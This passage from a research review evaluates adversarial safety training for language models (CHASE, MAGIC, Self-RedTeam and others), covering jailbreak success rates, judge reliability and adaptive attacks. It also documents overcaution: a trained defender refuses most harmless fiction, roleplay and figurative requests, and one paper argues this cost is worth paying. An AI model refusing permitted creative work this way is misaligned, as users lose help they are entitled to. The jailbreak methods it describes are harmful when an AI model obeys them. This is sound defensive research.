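All three methods keep updating the attacker, on the theory that a defender trained on fixed attacks will learn to resist only those. Liu and colleagues' results support this. When they trained Qwen2.5-14B on a fixed set of attacks, it gave harmful answers to 51.4% of the adversarial WildJailbreak prompts. Training it against an attacker that kept learning lowered this to 27.2%. Adding the fine-tuning on harmless prompts raised the rate to 37.2%, but restored conversational quality that the reinforcement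 learning had reduced.

*MAGIC* found no such benefit in the corresponding test. Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 19.8% of these prompts after training with the full method, but to 12.7% after training against a frozen attacker. The frozen attacker could already rewrite prompts in 20 styles, which may have provided enough variety. A defender trained only on plain requests also reached 12.7%, but it did so by refusing about half of the harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The defender trained against the frozen attacker answered 91.6% of those harmless prompts, and the one trained with the full method answered 96.8%, so in this experiment the learning attacker mainly helped the defender keep answering harmless prompts.

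Liu and colleagues also found that an attacker trained against a defender that never changed used one tactic for 86.3% of its attacks. When both sides learned together, no tactic made up more than 30%. CHASE's attacker trains against a fixed defender within each round, so its rewrites could become less varied in the same way. CHASE's results on held-out attacks suggest that the rewrites stayed somewhat varied, but Markasserithodi and colleagues don't measure this.

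### How reliable the scores are

CHASE used StrongREJECT for both training and testing, which may have inflated its results. MAGIC shows how large such an effect might be, because it used the classifier Qwen3Guard for both its training reward and its main test. When Qwen3Guard judged answers to plain HarmBench requests, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers fell from 25.0% to 1.9%. In the comparison judged by GPT-4o, the rate without any attack fell only from 25.6% to 13.4%. The two sets of requests may differ, so the choice of judge may not explain the whole gap.

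Self-RedTeam, however, gives some evidence that its training did not mostly exploit the judge's mistakes. Liu and colleagues trained one defender with WildGuard as the judge and another with Qwen3Guard, then tested both mainly with WildGuard. The defender trained with Qwen3Guard did better on eight of 11 measures. If the training had mostly exploited WildGuard's mistakes, the defender trained with WildGuard should have done better.

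Markasserithodi and colleagues also ran JailbreakBench's standard test, which uses Llama-3-70B as the judge. The attack success rate was 0% for direct requests and for PAIR and GCG prompts that had worked against other models, but 27.8% for hand-written jailbreaks with fixed roleplay personas.

The 0% for PAIR is much less reassuring than it looks, because those prompts were written for another model and weren't revised in response to the defender's refusals. When PAIR ran against the defender, the defender answered 85% to 89% of the prompts. The two tests used different judges, but a gap this wide probably also reflects the difference between replaying old attacks and writing new ones. The 27.8% is also a concern, since roleplay is one of the framings the defender trained on. It is unclear how much of the 0% is due to CHASE, because there are no results for the original model on this test.

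Using more judges may not solve the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that four open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, had given under attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four automated judges did only slightly better than guessing on average. Judges that agreed were often wrong together, so combining their votes didn't reliably help.

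The sample was harder than an ordinary test because it included only answers that a fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. The accuracy figures therefore don't apply to all of CHASE's results, but they suggest that many answers counted as successful attacks may be harmless.

To correct for the judge's false positives, the researchers multiply the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. Suppose training lowers the measured rate from 40% to 20%. If precision stays at 50%, the corrected rate still halves, from 20% to 10%. But if precision rises from 50% to 80%, the corrected rate falls only from 20% to 16%. Training a model to refuse changes how it writes, so precision could rise or fall. For CHASE, having people label a few hundred answers from before and after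 training would show how precision changed, if at all.

Chance in the choice of prompts is a smaller worry. Markasserithodi and colleagues give no error bars, but with 100 prompts per row, the 95% margin on a refusal rate is at most about ten percentage points. The rise from 8% to 15% under PAIR could be chance, but the rise from 38% to 79% under AutoDAN and the average drop of 0.207 are too large to come from the choice of prompts. However, they report no repeated training runs, so another run of the same recipe might produce a noticeably better or worse defender. They also tested only one 8-billion-parameter model with one adapter configuration.

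The attack methods were new to the defender, but some of the harmful requests may not have been. Markasserithodi and colleagues write that the attacker's training requests came from both BeaverTails and JailbreakBench, and the defender trained on the attacker's rewrites of them. The average score fell by 42% on the BeaverTails test requests, which came from a separate part of that dataset, and by 44% on JailbreakBench, so any overlap probably had little effect on the overall result.

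### Attackers who adapt to the defence

PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN are general-purpose attacks, and nobody adapted them to exploit weaknesses in CHASE. Defences often look much stronger against such attacks than against ones tailored to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences, including some that trained models on known attacks. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

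CHASE wasn't among those defences. The closest thing it had to an adaptive test was its own attacker, which trained against each new defender. By the third round, the defender answered 76% of the attacker's rewrites. That attacker had limited training and learned only from the defender's answers. A determined attacker could train for longer and could also study the published method to see which framings the defender had learned to refuse.

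A model with a high refusal rate can still be easy to break if attackers can try repeatedly. According to the second key update of the International AI Safety Report (2025), sophisticated attackers get past the safeguards of AI systems about half the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, this would correspond to a success rate of only about 7% per attempt. CHASE's best result on any held-out attack was a 94% refusal rate, under AutoDAN on JailbreakBench after three rounds, which leaves 6% of prompts answered. The comparison is rough because attempts on the same request are rarely independent.

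Safeguards can still make attacks slower and more expensive. The UK's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that work across many kinds of harmful request in every system it tested, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that finding them takes experts longer for some models and categories of harm. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models, and the estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between them. Two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every attack in the test.

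Developers usually combine refusal training with other safeguards, such as monitoring, so these results don't show how much refusal training contributes. Markasserithodi and colleagues don't report training an attacker against CHASE's final, third-round defender. A useful next step would be to train a new one against it, with a much larger budget, and have people judge the answers.

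## Refused harmless requests and lost ability

One round of CHASE made the defender better at refusing attacks, but it also refused many harmless requests and wrote worse answers to ordinary questions. Markasserithodi and colleagues report these results for the trained defender:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 everyday prompts from Alpaca | 0% refused |
| 250 safe prompts from XSTest | 44.4% answered |
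| 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest | 99.0% refused |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 5.50, down from 7.42 |

The 99.0% means less than it seems to, because the defender also refused 55.6% of the safe prompts. The paper doesn't give an XSTest score for the original model, which may have refused some of the safe prompts too.

### Why everyday prompts are a weak test

The 100 test prompts came from Alpaca, which also supplied the harmless third of the fine-tuning data. The defender had not seen these prompts, but it had just been fine-tuned on hundreds like them. Few of the test prompts involve a fictional character or an alarming word, so a defender that refused every request for a crime story could still pass this test.

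The sample is also small. If the defender refused 3% of such prompts, a test of 100 would still show no refusals about 5% of the time.

How often users would get needless refusals depends on what they ask. If a share w of their harmless requests resemble the XSTest prompts, and the defender answers all the others, it would refuse 0.556w of their harmless requests. That would be about 0.6% for a general assistant with w = 1%, and about 28% for a writing tool used by crime novelists with w = 50%.

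### Which harmless prompts the defender refuses

XSTest has 25 safe prompts of each type:

| Type of safe prompt | Answered |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Words with a second, harmless meaning | 44% |
| Nonsensical discrimination against real groups | 44% |
| Real discrimination against nonsensical groups | 40% |
| Violent words about harmless targets | 28% |
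| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
| Games and fiction | 8% |

The gap between the two kinds of privacy question is striking because a fictional character has no privacy to protect. Markasserithodi and colleagues group the last four types as fictional, scenario or roleplay prompts, and conclude that the defender's needless refusals are concentrated in this group.

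Only the last two types of safe prompt are clearly about fiction or games, and they account for 44 of the 139 refusals. The other 95 refusals came from the remaining 200 safe prompts, a rate of 47.5%. Some of those prompts use figurative language or a violent word about a harmless target, such as asking how to kill the lights, and involve no story or character. Fiction had the highest refusal rate, but about two thirds of the needless refusals had some other cause, possibly a reaction to alarming words or sensitive topics.

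### How a harmless story becomes a reason to refuse

The fine-tuning data covers three of the four combinations of content and framing:

| | Plain wording | Fiction or roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | refuse | refuse |
| Harmless | answer | few or no examples |

A model can fit this data equally well by refusing only harmful requests or by refusing anything harmful or fictional. The two rules differ only on harmless fiction, which the training hardly covers. The second rule may be easier to learn, because the attacker's rewrites disguise the harm but leave the fictional frame visible. The reinforcement learning stage can't correct a model that learns the second rule, because that stage includes no harmless prompts.

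In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how refusal spreads to the harmless parts of a harmful request. They call these parts refusal triggers. To isolate them, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each training request. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally.

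The researchers then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that already had most refusals removed. It refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests before training and all of them after training only on refusals of the harmful originals. When harmless examples made up 80% of the training loss by weight, it still refused 71.4%. The refusal rate fell to 45.4% for versions that GPT-4o had reworded to be much less like the originals, so the model was more likely to refuse harmless requests that were closer to the training data.

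Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Llama 2 model, where the harmless questions it refused were closer to the refusal triggers in its hidden states than the ones it answered. They studied ordinary harmful requests, not jailbreak rewrites, but a fictional frame repeated across hundreds of rewrites could easily become a trigger in the same way.

### Is it worth refusing fiction?

Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the refusals under the heading "The Cost is the Strength". They argue that by refusing fictional framings, the defender closes off the most common route of attack. They cite a 2023 study of ChatGPT jailbreaks by Yi Liu and others, in which 98% of the prompts involved some form of pretending and 90% used character roleplay.

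The 98% figure is the share of jailbreaks that use pretending. To decide whether to refuse fiction, a developer needs the share of pretending prompts that are jailbreaks, which could be very small. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak, and 5% of harmless requests involve a story or a role. Then

P(jailbreak | pretending) = (0.001 × 0.98) / (0.001 × 0.98 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.9%

A model that refused every request to pretend would refuse about 51 harmless requests for every jailbreak it stopped. That might be worthwhile if the jailbreaks could cause severe harm, for example by getting help with a biological weapon. It is harder to justify for the wide range of milder requests in BeaverTails, such as how to steal a neighbour's puppy.

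The researchers also cite the XSTest paper, which suggests that it may be worth refusing requests for "unsafe responses in fictional settings". But the defender scored 8% on safe questions about games and fiction, and the suggestion doesn't support refusing those.

Markasserithodi and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the defender "classifies by framing features rather than user intent". This undermines the defence, because an attacker can change the framing and keep the intent. The results fit this concern, since the defender refused 92% of the harmless questions about games and fiction but still let through more than a quarter of the handwritten roleplay jailbreaks.

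The pattern can fairly be called interpretable, because a developer can see which users it would affect. The effect might be acceptable in a customer service tool but would not be in a writing assistant.

### The drop in answer quality

The MT-Bench score fell by 1.92 points, or 26%. Coding and extracting information from text held up well, while mathematics, science and the humanities accounted for most of the loss. These are three of eight equally weighted categories, so they must have lost an average of at least 2.6 points each.

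This contradicts the claim that LoRA protects helpfulness, but it doesn't show why the answers got worse. At least two reasons are plausible.

One possible explanation is that the defender refused some of the questions. If every refusal received the lowest score of 1 and all other answers were as good as before, about 30% of the answers would have to be refusals to explain the whole drop. That seems high for ordinary questions, but training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse many harmless ones too. After Xue and colleagues trained their Llama model on harmful requests and about 22,000 Alpaca examples, it refused 95.75% of the school mathematics problems in GSM-8k. The CHASE defender can't refuse nearly that often, but counting the refusals among its MT-Bench answers would show how much they contributed to the drop.

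The other possibility is that fine-tuning on Alpaca made the defender's answers shorter. Alpaca's answers are often a sentence or two long. A model that copied this style might skip steps in mathematics and write thin essays, but still do well at extracting a date from a paragraph. Training one copy of the model on the Alpaca examples alone would test this.

Safety training doesn't have to reduce ability. Chen and colleagues report that Beacon raised the average reasoning accuracy of all four main models by 0.26 to 4.56 percentage points. These results are only loosely comparable with CHASE's, because the models reason before they answer and Beacon trains on harmless prompts throughout.

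### Three tests that can disagree

A defender can do well on two safety tests and still fail a third. *The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening* (ICML 2026) examines this problem in supervised fine-tuning against an attacker that keeps learning. It compares attackers trained by supervised fine-tuning with ones trained by GRPO over several turns of conversation. Within three rounds, the defence reduced the success of both kinds of attacker to levels classed as safe in the study.

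The protection didn't carry over to other attack families. The researchers trained separate defenders against PAIR, AutoDAN and Crescendo, which begins with harmless conversation and gradually moves towards a harmful request. Each defender still failed against at least 10% of attacks from families it hadn't trained on. The CHASE defender trained on PAIR prompts had the same weakness.

The researchers then trained against several attack families together and varied the share of harmless data. They tested each model for direct safety, refusals of harmless requests, and robustness across attack families. No share they tried produced a model that passed all three tests. For two of the three possible pairs of tests, a model that wasn't robust would have passed both.

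These findings depend on the pass thresholds and the kind of harmless data. Some mixture might pass if the limit on needless refusals were looser. Varying the amount of harmless data also can't show what would happen if the harmless prompts were more similar to the attacks.

The researchers propose that developers report all three results together and add a `hardened_against` field to a model's documentation, listing the attack families the model was certified against. They relate both proposals to Articles 9 and 13 of the EU AI Act, which cover risk management and transparency.

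CHASE shows how much the choice of test matters even when developers report all three. Direct requests had a 0% attack success rate against its defender, which refused none of the harmless prompts from Alpaca but more than half of those from XSTest.

### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

The most direct remedy is to add the missing combination, harmless requests framed like the attacks. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested this with a method much like CHASE's second stage. They sampled 64 answers from Llama-3-8B for each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts and kept the prompts that produced both harmful and safe answers. They then fine-tuned a rank-16 adapter on one of the model's own safe answers to each remaining prompt.

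Some versions trained on the half of these prompts that most often led to harmful answers, and others trained on a random half. The mixed versions trained on jailbreaks alternating with an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. A control version trained only on ordinary harmless prompts.

| Training of Llama-3-8B | Attack success | Refused jailbreak-like harmless prompts | Refused plain harmless prompts |
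|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

The attack success rates and the refusals of jailbreak-like prompts come from WildJailbreak, and the plain harmless prompts from WildGuardMix.

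Training on jailbreaks alone made the model refuse about four fifths of the harmless prompts that resembled them, even though it was trained on its own answers. Adding similar harmless prompts to the hardest half of the jailbreaks cut these refusals by about 35 percentage points and raised attack success by three points. This would be a good trade-off for most uses, but the unmixed versions still stopped more attacks, so the mixed versions are not strictly better, contrary to what Gupta and colleagues say.

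The smaller Llama-3.2-3B benefited less. With the mixed data, it still refused 52% to 72% of jailbreak-like harmless prompts, compared with 14% to 22% before training.

Among the mixed versions, training on the hardest half of the attacks stopped more attacks than training on a random half, but it also led to more needless refusals. CHASE uses only rewrites that got past the defender, so its data is more like the hardest half. Including some rewrites that the defender refused might reduce its needless refusals but also make it somewhat less safe.

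Gupta and colleagues argue that ordinary harmless prompts wouldn't help as much, because over-refusal happens on prompts that look like jailbreaks. They didn't mix ordinary prompts with the attacks to check. Xue and colleagues did make a similar comparison, between about 22,000 Alpaca examples and only 248 harmless examples built from the refusal triggers in the training data. These are the results for their Llama model:

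| Test | Untrained | With Alpaca | With trigger-matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmless JailbreakBench prompts | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Refused GSM-8k problems | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Refused OR-Bench prompts | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Attack success on harmful JailbreakBench prompts | 80% | 0% | 3% |

The 248 matched examples prevented far more needless refusals than the 22,000 ordinary ones, but gave slightly less protection against harmful requests. A Qwen2.5 model showed the same pattern, although it still refused 75% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts when trained with the matched data. The researchers counted refusals by keyword, which can misclassify answers, but such errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on GSM-8k.

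To apply this to CHASE, a trainer could remove the harmful request from each of the 800 rewrites, keep the story around it, and have the original model answer the result. Some answers would be needless refusals. Gupta and colleagues handled this by sampling four answers to each harmless prompt and keeping one that wasn't a refusal. The 8B model refused 17.5% of the time, so if every prompt had the same refusal rate, four samples would have included at least one non-refusal for 99.9% of prompts. The actual figure was 91%, so the refusals were concentrated on certain prompts. The trainer would need another source of answers for those prompts, or the data would leave out the harmless requests the model refuses most often.

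### Rewards and penalties for harmless prompts

Reinforcement learning can also protect harmless requests, as long as some are in the training data. Beacon's separate rewards and its penalty on harmless prompts both do this. With the penalty, the objective on those prompts is:

J_harmless = J_GRPO − λ · D(π ‖ π_base)

Here, π_base is the model before safety training. Unlike CHASE's penalty, which applies to harmful prompts and so discourages new refusals, this one leaves the model free to change its responses to those prompts.

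On Qwen3-8B, Chen and colleagues measured the two parts separately, with the rest of Beacon in place:

| Protection for harmless prompts | Refused safe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|
| Neither | 14.4% |
| Penalty only | 7.8% |
| Separate rewards only | 6.6% |
| Both | 1.2% |

The penalty alone reduced refusals by 6.6 points, and the rewards alone reduced them by 7.8. Together they reduced refusals by 13.2 points, nearly the sum of the two, so they seem to prevent mostly different refusals. The exact sizes of these reductions are uncertain because some other figures in this ablation are inconsistent.

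The penalty preserves the original model's needless refusals along with its good answers. The rewards can correct those refusals, but only if the model sometimes answers the prompt and the scorer can recognise a useful answer. Neither directly protects the model's answers to kinds of request that are missing from the harmless data, so adding both to CHASE with only Alpaca prompts would probably do little for requests for fiction.

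Other methods that train an attacker and a defender together have also limited over-refusal. The defenders in *Learning to Attack and Defend* answered more XSTest prompts than those trained by Self-RedTeam or AdvGame. *DACE* (2026) rewards the attacker for variety and keeps reusing earlier attacks so that the defender stays resistant to them. It beat MAGIC in 23 of 27 comparisons on harmful requests, and the two methods' defenders answered harmless requests about equally often. More varied attacks can therefore improve safety without necessarily causing more refusals of harmless requests.

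*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with opposing rewards to train models that reason before answering. Training a model to examine the unsafe interpretation of a request also made it more robust to attacks that insert text into its reasoning. The approach suits ambiguous requests, where a model has to consider both interpretations before choosing.

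### Answering the safe part of a request

All of these remedies teach the model to choose between answering and refusing. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's alternative, which is to judge whether the model's answer is safe. They argue that refusal training is brittle when a user's intent is hidden. It also handles dual-use subjects such as biology badly, because a general answer may be safe while a detailed one helps someone cause harm.

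OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person could be planning a celebration or building explosives. Safe completion trains the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, so it can give part of the information without guessing the person's intent.

This would suit fiction well. If a user asks for a scene in which a character forges a prescription, the model could describe the character's nerves and the pharmacist's suspicion but leave out any method a forger could use. A novelist would still get most of what they wanted.

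CHASE's reward doesn't allow for this. If the judge labeled the safe scene as complying with the request, the scene would earn 0, the same as a full set of forging instructions. StrongREJECT could also score it as a partly successful attack. Ratings of 4 for convincingness and 1 for specificity would give it (4 + 1 − 2)/8 = 0.375. A trainer who wanted safe completions would need a judge that checks for usable harmful information, not just for a refusal.

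That judgment is harder than recognising a refusal, and mistakes could let dangerous details through. An attacker might also combine harmless-looking pieces from several conversations. OpenAI introduced safe completion with GPT-5 and claims that it improved safety and helpfulness compared with refusal training. That is the developer's own assessment of a large model with other safeguards, so it doesn't show how well the method would work in an 8-billion-parameter defender attacked with rewrites like those in CHASE.
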